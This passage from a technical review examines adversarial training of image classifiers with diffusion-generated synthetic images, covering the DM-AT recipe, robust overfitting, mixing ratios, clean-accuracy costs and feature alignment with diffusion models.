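| Too little variety | Most generated images have another generated image as their nearest neighbour. A classifier trained on them is far more robust on new generated images than on real ones. |
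| Copied training images | FID looks excellent, but generated images have many more nearest neighbours in the training set than in the test set. |
| Wrong labels | An accurate ordinary classifier often disagrees with the assigned class. |
| Unequal classes | Some classes have far more images than others after pseudo-labelling. Gowal and colleagues avoided this by sampling until every class had 100,000. |
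| Too strict a filter | FID rises after filtering, or a random selection of the same size trains a more robust classifier. |
| Hidden external data | None of these measures reveals it. The only way to find out is to check which images the generator and the labelling classifier trained on. |

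## Training on the mixture and testing for overfitting

A researcher with labelled synthetic images must decide how to mix them with the originals and how long to train. Most work since 2023 has followed the recipe of Wang and colleagues, known as DM-AT (diffusion models with adversarial training). Huang and colleagues still treated it as the state of the art in 2026 and built their own method on it. Wang and colleagues took most of their settings from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 paper by Rebuffi and colleagues.

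### The DM-AT recipe

The settings below are for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a million images from an EDM that saw only the CIFAR-10 training set.

1. Set aside 1,024 training images for choosing the best checkpoint.
2. Fill each batch of 512 with about 154 original and 358 synthetic images, then crop and flip them at random.
3. Attack every image in the batch with ten PGD steps of 2/255, within the budget of 8/255.
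4. Compute the TRADES loss with $\beta = 5$ and label smoothing of 0.1, and update the weights.
5. Update the running average of the weights.
6. After 98 batches (one epoch), measure robust accuracy on the 1,024 images with PGD-40, and save the network if it is the best so far.
7. Continue for 400 epochs while lowering the learning rate from 0.2 along a cosine curve.

Every epoch contains 50,000 images, so a 400-epoch run processes 20 million images and takes the same time with or without a generator. Extra training therefore can't explain a difference between runs that use a generator and runs that don't.

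The attack budget allows each pixel value a range 16/255 wide, and ten steps of 2/255 are enough to cross that range from any starting point.

Label smoothing lowers the training target for the labelled class from 1 to about 0.9 and shares the rest among the other classes, which discourages extremely confident predictions. With smoothing of 0.1, Wang and colleagues measured 63.35 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 62.83 without it. Raising the smoothing to 0.4 removed nearly all of this gain.

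The running average of the weights keeps 99.5 per cent of its old value at each update, so weights from 200 updates ago, or about two epochs, count roughly a third as much as the newest ones. Averaging works best when something else prevents overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it raised robust accuracy even when they had already stopped the overfitting by adding 500,000 external photographs.

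The learning rate falls gradually instead of in abrupt cuts. Gowal and colleagues wrote that early stopping is unnecessary with a cosine schedule, although they kept it for consistency with earlier work. The schedule alone can't make early stopping unnecessary, because Rice and colleagues had found overfitting with a cosine schedule too, and Wang and colleagues' runs without synthetic images also lost 9 points.

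### How much of each batch should be original

Gowal and colleagues wrote the training objective for a mixture as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}[\ell_\theta] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}[\ell_\theta]$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the loss under attack and $\alpha$ is the share of original images in each batch. Wang and colleagues call this share the original-to-generated ratio, so a ratio of 0.3 means 30 per cent original.

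If we simply pooled 50,000 original and a million synthetic images, the originals would make up less than 5 per cent of each batch. A ratio of 0.3 raises their share to 30 per cent, which gives each original image 8.6 times the weight of a synthetic one. Raising the ratio makes the batches more realistic but leaves less room for images that add something new.

With a million EDM images, clean and robust accuracy were both highest at a ratio of 0.3. With 5 million images, Wang and colleagues compared ratios of 0.2 and 0.3 at three combinations of batch size and training length. Robust accuracy was 0.20, 0.13 and 0.05 points higher at 0.2. These differences are about the size of the variation between identical runs, so the exact ratio hardly matters in this range. Wang and colleagues used 0.2 for their larger sets.

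The best ratio of original to synthetic images depends on the quality of the synthetic ones. Gowal and colleagues' blurry Gaussian images worked best when 80 per cent of each batch was original. On SVHN, researchers used 40 per cent originals with DDPM images and 20 per cent with EDM images. Better synthetic images can apparently replace more of the originals, but not all of them. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 was 2.3 points more robust when trained on originals and DDPM images together than on DDPM images alone.

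### Batch size and augmentation

Wang and colleagues tested five batch sizes with 5 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy rose from 63.90 per cent with batches of 128 to 65.50 per cent with batches of 2,048. Earlier work without added images had found that 128 worked best, so the team concluded that larger batches help when data is plentiful.

Other results in the same paper cast doubt on this conclusion. The batch-size test gives 65.21 per cent for batches of 512, but two other runs with the same batch size and the same number of images and epochs gave 64.05 and 64.25 per cent. The batch-size test may have used different settings from those stated. With 20 million images and 400 epochs, batches of 2,048 ended at 63.84 per cent and batches of 512 at 64.16 per cent. Larger batches make it easier to spread the work over several GPUs, but the evidence that they improve robustness is weak.

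Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on a million EDM images and found that none of five more elaborate data augmentation methods beat random cropping and flipping. Cropping and flipping gave 63.35 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 63.30 for Cutout, 63.24 for IDBH, 63.12 for RandAugment, 62.86 for AutoAugment and 62.81 for CutMix. IDBH was designed specifically for adversarial training and had been the best of these methods without added data.

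The results of Rebuffi and colleagues suggest why augmentation stops helping. They trained two sizes of network with weight averaging and measured these robust accuracies, in per cent:

| Added images | WRN-28-10, cropping | WRN-28-10, CutMix | WRN-70-16, cropping | WRN-70-16, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44 | 57.50 | 57.17 | 60.07 |
| 1 million from DDPM | 60.73 | 60.73 | 63.58 | 64.20 |
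| 500,000 external photographs | 63.05 | 62.06 | 65.88 | 66.56 |

Without added images, CutMix adds about 3 points on both networks. With added images, it brings no gain or a loss on the smaller network and adds about 0.6 points on the larger one. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that the smaller network lacks the capacity to learn from the added images and the altered ones at once. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benefit of augmentation depends on implementation details. They tested it only on the smaller network, so their results don't rule out a small benefit on larger ones.

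### How many images stop the drop

The most direct test of whether synthetic images prevent robust overfitting is to vary their number and train to the end each time. Wang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, training for 400 epochs with a batch size of 512. The table below gives robust accuracy against AutoAttack, in percent. Its second column shows how often training uses each synthetic image on average, assuming a ratio of 0.3 throughout.

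| Synthetic images | Uses of each one | Best epoch | Robust, best | Robust, final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 0.00 |
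| 10 million | 1.4 | 396 | 64.19 | 64.28 | −0.09 |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 399 | 64.27 | 64.16 | 0.11 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

The best-to-last drop shrinks with every increase in synthetic images up to 500,000, where it disappears. The best checkpoint also moves from the first quarter of the run to its last few epochs. The pattern is similar against PGD-40, where the drop is 9.19 points without synthetic images and 0.17 with a million. The PGD-40 drops are slightly inflated because Wang and colleagues took the highest test accuracy at any epoch as the best.

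A small synthetic set does not prevent robust overfitting. With 100,000 synthetic images, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint was 4.5 points higher than without them. But robust accuracy then fell 5.4 points as training continued, ending slightly below the level early stopping alone would have given.

In Wang and colleagues' results, final robust accuracy rises by another 1.74 points between 500,000 and 50 million images, while the standard deviation between runs is only 0.12. They nevertheless write that there is no significant improvement after 500,000 images, because the network lacks the capacity to use them all. But the same architecture became several points more robust when they trained it for longer, so it can't have run out of capacity after 400 epochs.

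A simpler explanation for the flat results at the end of the table is that the runs are too short to use the largest sets. With 30 per cent originals, a 400-epoch run uses at most 14 million synthetic images, so it leaves out at least 36 million of the 50 million. The last two rows are therefore nearly the same experiment.

These results come from single runs of one architecture on one dataset. Wang and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet, but they report best and final checkpoints side by side only for CIFAR-10.

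### Training for longer

Wang and colleagues also tested whether synthetic images make longer training worthwhile. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 to 2,400 epochs with 20 million images, batches of 2,048 and a ratio of 0.2. Robust accuracies are again percentages against AutoAttack.

| Epochs | Synthetic images | Uses of each original | Robust, best | Robust, final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
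| 400 | None | 400 | 54.57 | 44.89 | 9.68 |
| 800 | None | 800 | 53.13 | 44.58 | 8.55 |
| 400 | 20 million | 80 | 63.69 | 63.84 | −0.15 |
| 800 | 20 million | 160 | 65.66 | 65.63 | 0.03 |
| 1,200 | 20 million | 240 | 66.31 | 66.60 | −0.29 |
| 1,600 | 20 million | 320 | 67.14 | 67.10 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 20 million | 400 | 67.22 | 67.17 | 0.05 |
| 2,400 | 20 million | 480 | 67.31 | 67.30 | 0.01 |

Without synthetic images, doubling the length of training lowered the best robust accuracy by 1.4 points. With them, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the final accuracy by almost 3.5 points, and no run had a meaningful drop.

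Nearly all of this improvement comes in the first 1,600 epochs. The last 800 take another 46 hours on four A100 GPUs and add only 0.2 points.

Some of the early improvement is probably due to the large batches. With a batch size of 2,048, each epoch has only about 24 weight updates, so the 400-epoch run makes a quarter as many updates as the runs in the previous table. Wang and colleagues describe their short runs as underfitted. The improvement with longer training is better evidence for this than the differences between best and final checkpoints, which are too small to mean much.

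Larger synthetic sets improve robust accuracy more in longer runs. After 400 epochs, 20 million images gave about the same robust accuracy as 5 million. After 1,600 epochs, robust accuracy was 66.34 per cent with 5 million images, 67.10 per cent with 20 million and 67.17 per cent with 50 million.

### How far fewer repeats explain the result

A 400-epoch run without synthetic images uses every original 400 times. At a ratio of 0.3, a run of the same length uses 6 million original images and 14 million synthetic ones, counting repeats, so each original appears 120 times. Each synthetic image appears 140 times if there are 100,000 of them, but only 14 times if there are a million. Fewer repeats should reduce memorisation, and therefore overfitting.

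The timing of the peaks supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues' three runs without synthetic images peaked at epochs 86, 88 and 91, although the runs differed in length and batch size. The learning rate must have been higher at epoch 88 of the 800-epoch run than at epoch 86 of the 400-epoch run with the same settings, so the number of times each image has been used seems to predict the peak better than the learning rate does.

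Robust accuracy peaked at epoch 171 with 50,000 synthetic images and at epoch 274 with 100,000. Training had then used each synthetic image about 120 and 96 times, respectively. Robust accuracy seems to start falling once training has used most of the images in the mixture roughly 100 times. With 200,000 synthetic images, training uses each one only 70 times by the end of the run, and the drop is small. With 500,000 or more, it uses each one at most 28 times. This pattern fits all the runs, but there are only a few of them, and the choice of best epoch is noisy.

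If the pattern holds, synthetic images only delay robust overfitting. With a million images and a ratio of 0.3, each image would reach 90 uses only after about 2,600 epochs. Wang and colleagues' longest run with a million images lasted 800 epochs and used each one 28 times. Their 2,400-epoch run used each of its 20 million images about five times. The drop was absent at every training length they tested, but they didn't train long enough on a fixed set to find out whether it would return.

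This explanation doesn't fully account for the original images. The 2,400-epoch run used each of them 480 times, more often than the 400-epoch run that overfitted badly, yet its robust accuracy didn't fall. One likely reason is that 80 per cent of each batch consisted of synthetic images the network had hardly seen before. If the network memorised an attack on an original image in a way that made it less robust elsewhere, its loss on the synthetic images would rise and the next updates would correct the problem.

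This correction would work only if the synthetic images resembled real ones, and an experiment by Rebuffi and colleagues is consistent with that. In separate runs without weight averaging, they added a million images from DDPM, BigGAN or VDVAE to the originals. Only the DDPM images prevented the drop after the learning rate was cut. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because they tuned the share of originals separately for each generator, and the BigGAN and VDVAE runs may have repeated the originals more often.

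With good images, the drop disappears largely because images are repeated less often, but a large set of poor images doesn't have the same effect.

### How much of the robust generalisation gap remains

Wang and colleagues report a robust generalisation gap of nearly 60 points without synthetic images, which is slightly too high for the run in their table. That run ended with a robust accuracy of 46.47 per cent on test images against PGD-40, so the gap could not exceed 53.53 points even if the network resisted every attack on its training images. The training loss was close to zero, so the true gap was probably near this limit.

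Wang and colleagues plot training and test accuracy for the runs with synthetic images but don't give the size of the gap. With a million images, final robust accuracy on test images was 64.50 per cent against PGD-40, so the gap was at most 35.50 points. It was probably well below that, because robust accuracy on the training images falls as the synthetic set grows. Wang and colleagues also report that the gap stops narrowing after about 500,000 images, which implies that some of it remains.

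Higher test accuracy accounts for about 18 points of the reduction, and lower training accuracy for the rest. Wang and colleagues think that training accuracy falls because some EDM images are hard to classify robustly. Repeating each image fewer times would also lower training accuracy, since the network has less chance to memorise it. The size of the remaining gap also depends on which training images we count. The run with a million synthetic images uses each original 120 times and each synthetic image only 14 times, so robust accuracy is probably higher on the originals.

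Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) report exact figures for a much smaller synthetic set in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*. They added 50,000 DDPM images to CIFAR-10 and trained a WRN-28-10 with each of seven methods. Robust accuracy rose with every method, by between 1.28 and 3.82 points. The robust generalisation gap narrowed by 0.4 to 1.4 points with five methods and widened by 1.5 and 1.9 points with the other two. With adversarial weight perturbation, for example, the gap narrowed from 6.90 to 6.11 points.

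These gaps are far smaller than those Wang and colleagues reported because the runs lasted only 100 epochs and ended 20 epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, which left little time for memorisation. The figures are also somewhat unreliable. For one of the two methods whose gap widened, the paper gives the gap without synthetic images as 7.92 points in one place and 9.38 in another. If the second figure is correct, the gap hardly changed. The results still show that synthetic images can improve robust accuracy on test images without changing the gap much.

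Wang and colleagues also claim a smaller "generalization gap between clean and robust accuracy". If this means clean accuracy minus robust accuracy on test images, the gap shrank modestly, from 30.2 points at the best checkpoint without synthetic images to 27.4 at the end of training with a million of them.

### Splitting the gain

At the end of a 400-epoch run, adding a million synthetic images raises robust accuracy from 45.29 to 63.50 per cent, a gain of 18.21 points. Early stopping alone would have given 54.37 per cent, or 9.08 of those points. The other 9.13 require the synthetic images. The table splits the gain the same way for other runs, in percentage points.

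| Synthetic images and epochs | Total gain at the final checkpoint | Available from early stopping | Only with new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, 400 epochs | 8.13 | 9.08 | −0.95 |
| 500,000, 400 epochs | 17.48 | 9.08 | 8.40 |
| 1 million, 400 epochs | 18.21 | 9.08 | 9.13 |
| 50 million, 400 epochs | 19.22 | 9.08 | 10.14 |
| 20 million, 2,400 epochs | 22.41 | 9.68 | 12.73 |

The last row uses the 400-epoch run with batches of 2,048 as its baseline. Training for 400 epochs with synthetic images produced 9.27 points of the 12.73-point gain, and longer training added the other 3.46. It makes sense to credit the images with both parts, because longer training without them made the network less robust.

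With early stopping, the run with 100,000 images gains 4.48 points over the early-stopped baseline, so those images can help despite the negative figure. With 500,000 images or more, early stopping no longer makes a difference.

The gain from synthetic images is smaller when measured against a stronger baseline. Rebuffi and colleagues started from almost the same early-stopped baseline (54.44 per cent) and reached 57.50 per cent with a WRN-28-10, CutMix and weight averaging. Compared with the 57.50 per cent result, a million synthetic images add 6.0 points instead of 9.1, and the 2,400-epoch run adds 9.8 instead of 12.7.

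## Checking what happens to clean accuracy

Synthetic images also raise clean accuracy. With a million of them, the gain on the CIFAR datasets is roughly 6 to 9 points. The resulting networks still misclassify more unaltered images than ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture do.

### Gains over other adversarially trained networks

Wang and colleagues recorded clean accuracy in the same CIFAR-10 runs where they varied the number of synthetic images. Every run used a WRN-28-10, 400 epochs and $\beta = 5$, so the comparison is well controlled. The figures are percentages, and "highest" means the best clean accuracy at any epoch.

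| Synthetic images | Clean, highest | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55 | 82.59 |
| 50,000 | 86.15 | 85.47 |
| 100,000 | 88.20 | 87.47 |
| 200,000 | 89.71 | 89.48 |
| 500,000 | 90.76 | 90.58 |
| 1 million | 91.13 | 90.89 |
| 50 million | 91.24 | 91.15 |

Final clean accuracy is 8.3 points higher with a million synthetic images than with none. Early stopping alone would have gained about 2 of those points by avoiding the decline late in the baseline run, but the other 6.3 require the images.

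Clean accuracy improves even when there are too few synthetic images to stop robust overfitting. The run with 100,000 images ended with slightly lower robust accuracy than an early-stopped network trained without any, but its clean accuracy was 2.9 points higher, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

Longer training helps clean accuracy less than it helps robust accuracy. With 20 million images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final clean accuracy from 91.45 to 92.54 per cent, an increase about a third as large as the gain in robust accuracy. The 1,600-epoch run reached 92.61 per cent.

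The comparisons for CIFAR-100 and SVHN are less controlled, because Wang and colleagues took the baselines from earlier papers. All the networks below were trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and their robust accuracy was measured against AutoAttack.

| Dataset and architecture | Synthetic images | Epochs | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | None | 200 | 60.86 | 30.03 |
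| | 1 million, DDPM | 800 | 63.56 | 34.64 |
| | 1 million, EDM | 400 | 70.21 | 38.69 |
| | 50 million, EDM | 2,000 | 75.22 | 42.67 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 800 | 62.41 | 32.06 |
| | 1 million, EDM | 400 | 68.06 | 35.65 |
| | 50 million, EDM | 1,600 | 72.58 | 38.83 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | None | 400 | 92.87 | 56.83 |
| | 1 million, DDPM | 800 | 94.39 | 61.09 |
| | 1 million, EDM | 800 | 95.19 | 61.85 |
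| | 50 million, EDM | 1,600 | 95.56 | 64.01 |

On CIFAR-100, the WRN-70-16's clean accuracy is 9.35 points higher with a million EDM images, but that run was twice as long as the baseline. For the WRN-28-10, the nearest baseline comes from another paper, *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), where the same architecture trained with TRADES and no added images reached 59.51 per cent. That is 8.55 points lower than with a million EDM images. On SVHN, the gain is 2.32 points, but that run also used twice as many epochs and larger batches.

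Longer training alone probably doesn't explain these gains. When Wang and colleagues doubled the length of a CIFAR-10 run without synthetic images, clean accuracy at the most robust checkpoint fell from 84.41 to 83.60 per cent.

On CIFAR-100, DDPM images raised the WRN-70-16's clean accuracy by 2.7 points, and EDM images raised it by another 6.65 points in half as many epochs. The pseudo-labels on the DDPM images probably explain part of the difference.

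### The clean accuracy still lost

Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary WRN-28-10 to score and label images, and it serves as a baseline for the remaining drop in clean accuracy. The drops below are in percentage points, for a perturbation budget of 8/255. The longest runs lasted 2,400 epochs with 20 million images on CIFAR-10 and 1,600 epochs with 50 million on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Cost, no synthetic images | Cost, 1 million | Cost, longest run |
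|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.15 | 11.6 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.47 | 21.0 | 12.4 | 7.9 |

The full recipe therefore removes about two thirds of the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and slightly less on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 reduction is less certain because the drop without synthetic images is measured on the TRADES network of Wang, Ye and colleagues. These results fit Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation that some of the drop comes from a shortage of data.

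The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the size of the attack used in training. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at several attack budgets, without synthetic images. Clean accuracy was 95.37 per cent with ordinary training. It fell by 0.7 points with a budget of 1/255, 2.2 with 2/255, 4.5 with 4/255 and 9.0 with 8/255.

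Under the weaker $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255, synthetic images nearly eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. The WRN-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained on 50 million images reached 95.16 per cent, only a point below the normally trained network.

#### How the leaderboard compares

Bunzel's *VanillaBench* covers many more models but measures the loss in clean accuracy less exactly. For 94 of the 184 entries with an architecture match, he found no published score for the exact architecture and used a related network instead. Using only exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 result considerably. The losses below are in percentage points.

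| Leaderboard | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches | Range, exact matches | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 2.18 to 15.76 | 41 of 96 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 0.84 to 6.95 | 9 of 20 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 6.90 to 21.52 | 10 of 38 |

The mean of 17.47 points for CIFAR-100 is almost certainly too high. Bunzel lists a WRN-70-16 with 75.13 per cent clean accuracy and a loss of 20.21 points, which implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34 per cent, the *CIFAR-10* score of the network he used as a substitute for WRN-70-16. The same mistake would also explain the largest CIFAR-100 loss in his results, 34.48 points, since 95.34 minus 34.48 is 60.86, the accuracy of the WRN-70-16 without synthetic images. Measured against an ordinary WRN-28-10, the network with 75.13 per cent would lose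 only about 5 points. The mean over the ten exact matches avoids the problem but is based on few models.

The leaderboard averages also don't isolate the effect of synthetic images on clean accuracy. The entries date from 2018 to 2024, and Bunzel doesn't separate those that used such images from the rest. The mean clean accuracy of CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 rose from 87.50 per cent for 2022 to 93.16 for 2023, when EDM images came into use, then fell to 91.42 for 2024. Architectures and other methods changed over the same years, so we can't tell from these means how much the images contributed. His comparison doesn't cover SVHN.

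Even with exact matches, the ordinary network's accuracy depends on how well it was trained. Bunzel uses 93.02 per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while Hou and Liu trained one to 95.09 per cent. Switching from one baseline to the other changes the measured drop in clean accuracy by about 2 points, more than the gain reported for many of the methods below.

### Whether ordinary training benefits too

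The WRN-28-10 figures for the drop in clean accuracy compare robust networks trained on synthetic images with ordinary networks trained without them. If synthetic images also raise the clean accuracy of ordinary networks, a fair comparison would use that higher baseline and show a larger drop.

Bayat and Rish (2024), in *Adversarial Training with Synthesized Data*, report that synthetic images significantly benefit adversarial training but not ordinary training. They also report that the images improve generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images, without reducing robustness.

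Their explanation starts from sample difficulty, meaning how hard each training image is for a network to learn. They found that learning is steadier and more gradual in adversarial training than in ordinary training, and that predictions are less overconfident. From this they infer that adversarial training steers the network away from features that are easy to learn but easy for an attacker to disrupt. They argue that the more robust features should also generalise better, but that robust overfitting forces a choice between generalisation and robustness. They propose using synthetic images to avoid that choice.

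The claim about adversarial training agrees with the much larger experiments of Wang and colleagues. Bayat and Rish's workshop poster is not enough to support the claim about ordinary training. An ordinary network makes so few errors on CIFAR-10 that extra images can't help much, whatever features it has learned. CIFAR-100 would be a better test, since an ordinary WRN-28-10 still gets almost one image in five wrong on it. Steadier learning is also only indirect evidence about features, because the attacks could make a network learn more gradually just by making its task harder.

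Attack strength also affects clean accuracy. Bayat and Rish build on research in which adversarial examples improve clean accuracy. That improvement doesn't occur at every budget in the usual CIFAR-10 setting, where Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 lost 2 points of clean accuracy at 1/255 and 11 at 8/255.

Sehwag and colleagues found that the difference in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added StyleGAN images. This is consistent with the idea that adversarial training benefits more from synthetic images than ordinary training does. To settle how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses, someone would have to train ordinary and adversarial networks of the same architecture on the same mixture of original and synthetic images, for equally long.

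### How much robustness the lost accuracy buys

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a million EDM images, using different values of the TRADES weight $\beta$. An image counts as robustly classified only if the network also classifies the unaltered version correctly, so dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under attack.

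| $\beta$ | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Correct images that survive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46 | 62.32 | 67.4 |
| 3 | 91.83 | 63.03 | 68.6 |
| 4 | 91.30 | 63.11 | 69.1 |
| 5 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 69.5 |
| 6 | 90.77 | 63.23 | 69.7 |
| 7 | 90.39 | 63.29 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 90.25 | 63.19 | 70.0 |

Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.34 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.03 points. Raising it from 5 to 8 lowers clean accuracy by another 0.87 points without improving robust accuracy. The share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack still rises slightly, but the network classifies fewer clean images correctly, and the two effects cancel.

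Wang and colleagues conclude that a large $\beta$ reduces robustness when training includes synthetic images. The fall from 63.35 to 63.19 per cent is too small to establish that, since identical runs vary by about 0.12 points. A plateau fits the data better. We also cannot tell whether the synthetic images cause the plateau, because there is no matching set of runs without them.

Published losses in clean accuracy partly reflect a preference for robustness. Wang and colleagues chose $\beta = 5$ because it gave the highest robust accuracy. With $\beta = 3$, clean accuracy would have been 0.71 points higher and robust accuracy 0.32 points lower, a trade many users would accept. Lowering the weight further to $\beta = 2$ reduces the loss in clean accuracy from 5.0 points to 3.7, so most of it remains.

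A better training recipe can improve clean and robust accuracy together. The 2,400-epoch run with 20 million images kept $\beta$ at 5 and reached 92.44 per cent clean accuracy. The short run with $\beta = 2$ had about the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 5 points lower.

### Aligning the classifier with the diffusion model

Huang and colleagues call their method of matching a classifier's features to the diffusion model's "diffusion representation alignment". On CIFAR, it adds these steps to the DM-AT recipe:

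1. Attack the training image $x$ with PGD as usual to get $\hat x$.
2. Pass $\hat x$ through the classifier and record its features $h(\hat x)$, the list of numbers from which the last layer chooses a class.
3. Add a little Gaussian noise to the unattacked image, giving $x_t$, and pass it with its label through the frozen EDM model.
4. Record the activations $d(x_t)$ near the middle of that model and average them over all positions in the image.
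5. Use a small three-layer network $g$ to convert the classifier's features into a list of the same length as the diffusion model's.
6. Add the following loss to the TRADES loss, and update the classifier and $g$:

$$-\lambda\,\frac{g(h(\hat x))\cdot d(x_t)}{\|g(h(\hat x))\|\,\|d(x_t)\|}, \qquad \lambda = 1.2$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In runs with more than a million synthetic images, the researchers also drew a second, random noise level for each image and averaged the two similarities.

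The extra steps lengthen CIFAR training by only about 4 per cent, because the repeated passes for the PGD attack take up most of the training time. The finished classifier doesn't use the diffusion model or $g$, so it runs as fast as before.

The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255, both in per cent. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer with patches of 2×2 pixels. The results with alignment are means of three runs.

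| Dataset and network | Synthetic images | Clean, without alignment | Clean, with | Robust, without alignment | Robust, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62 | 89.18 | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 | 92.32 | 63.35 | 64.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 93.17 | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 92.21 | 93.26 | 66.41 | 67.68 |
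| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 | 95.13 | 71.31 | 72.03 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34 | 69.85 | 35.72 | 36.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.53 | 69.95 | 36.52 | 37.43 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise in every row. When training includes synthetic images, the gains are modest, but in most cases they are several times the variation between runs. For the WRN-28-10 with 20 million images, alignment reduces the drop in clean accuracy from 3.7 points to 3.0.

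Alignment seems to raise clean accuracy more than extra training does. With a million images, extending the unaligned run from 400 to 800 epochs raised clean accuracy by 0.31 points and robust accuracy by 0.61. Alignment at 400 epochs raised clean accuracy by 1.20 points and robust accuracy by 0.74.

Huang and colleagues describe alignment and synthetic images as complementary, but the results only partly support this. Alignment adds 4.56 points of clean accuracy to a network trained without synthetic images, 1.20 points to one trained with a million, and 0.73 points to one trained with 20 million. The architectures and training lengths differ a little, but the pattern suggests that the two methods supply much of the same information. Some overlap is unsurprising, since both get it from a diffusion model trained on the same 50,000 photographs.

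#### Why the diffusion model is a useful target

Huang and colleagues measured how widely a network's features spread and how much an attack moves them. Adversarial training reduced the movement but also the spread, so the network distinguished fewer kinds of detail. The diffusion model's features were more spread out than those of both ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, and attacks moved them less than they moved an ordinary classifier's features. Aligning a robust classifier's features with the diffusion model's could therefore restore some of the detail needed for clean accuracy.

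The diffusion model's useful features appear to come from learning to remove noise, not merely from seeing noisy images. The researchers trained the same kind of network to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them, and used it as the alignment target. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62 per cent, below the 63.35 per cent of a network trained without alignment.

The target can also come from outside the original training set. Aligning with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator trained on external data, gave 91.59 per cent clean and 63.60 per cent robust accuracy. Both figures are lower than with the EDM model trained only on CIFAR-10, so the gains in the table do not come from external data.

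### IKL and ADR

Huang and colleagues contrast their method with two from 2024. They write that both reportedly gain robustness but lose clean accuracy when training includes synthetic images. IKL, from Cui and colleagues, modifies the Kullback–Leibler term in the TRADES loss. ADR, from Wu and colleagues, replaces the fixed training labels with softer ones based on the predictions of a running-average copy of the network.

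Their CIFAR-10 comparison supports this for IKL, although the trade-off is small. With a WRN-28-10 and 20 million synthetic images, IKL lowered clean accuracy from 92.44 to 92.16 per cent and raised robust accuracy from 67.31 to 67.75 per cent. With a WRN-34-10 and no synthetic images, it raised clean accuracy from 84.62 to 85.31 per cent and robust accuracy from 55.27 to 57.15 per cent.

The ADR comparison includes only a run without synthetic images. In that run, clean accuracy rose from 84.62 to 86.11 per cent while robust accuracy stayed the same, so the table does not support the claim that ADR trades clean accuracy for robustness.

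IKL's results also suggest that testing a method without synthetic images can be misleading. The baseline in such tests has overfitted or is close to it, so almost anything that reduces memorisation can raise both clean and robust accuracy. Once synthetic images have reduced memorisation, the same method may only raise one accuracy while lowering the other.

### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

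A different approach keeps two networks and combines their answers. Let $g(x)$ be the ordinary network's class probabilities and $h(x)$ the robust network's. The mixed classifier chooses the class with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x)$$

An attacker can usually make the ordinary network completely confident in a wrong class, which gives that class a lead of $1-\alpha$ in the mixture. If the robust network still favours the correct class by a margin $m$, it contributes a lead of $\alpha m$ for the correct class. The mixture therefore still classifies the image correctly whenever $m > (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the robust network needs a margin of more than 0.25.

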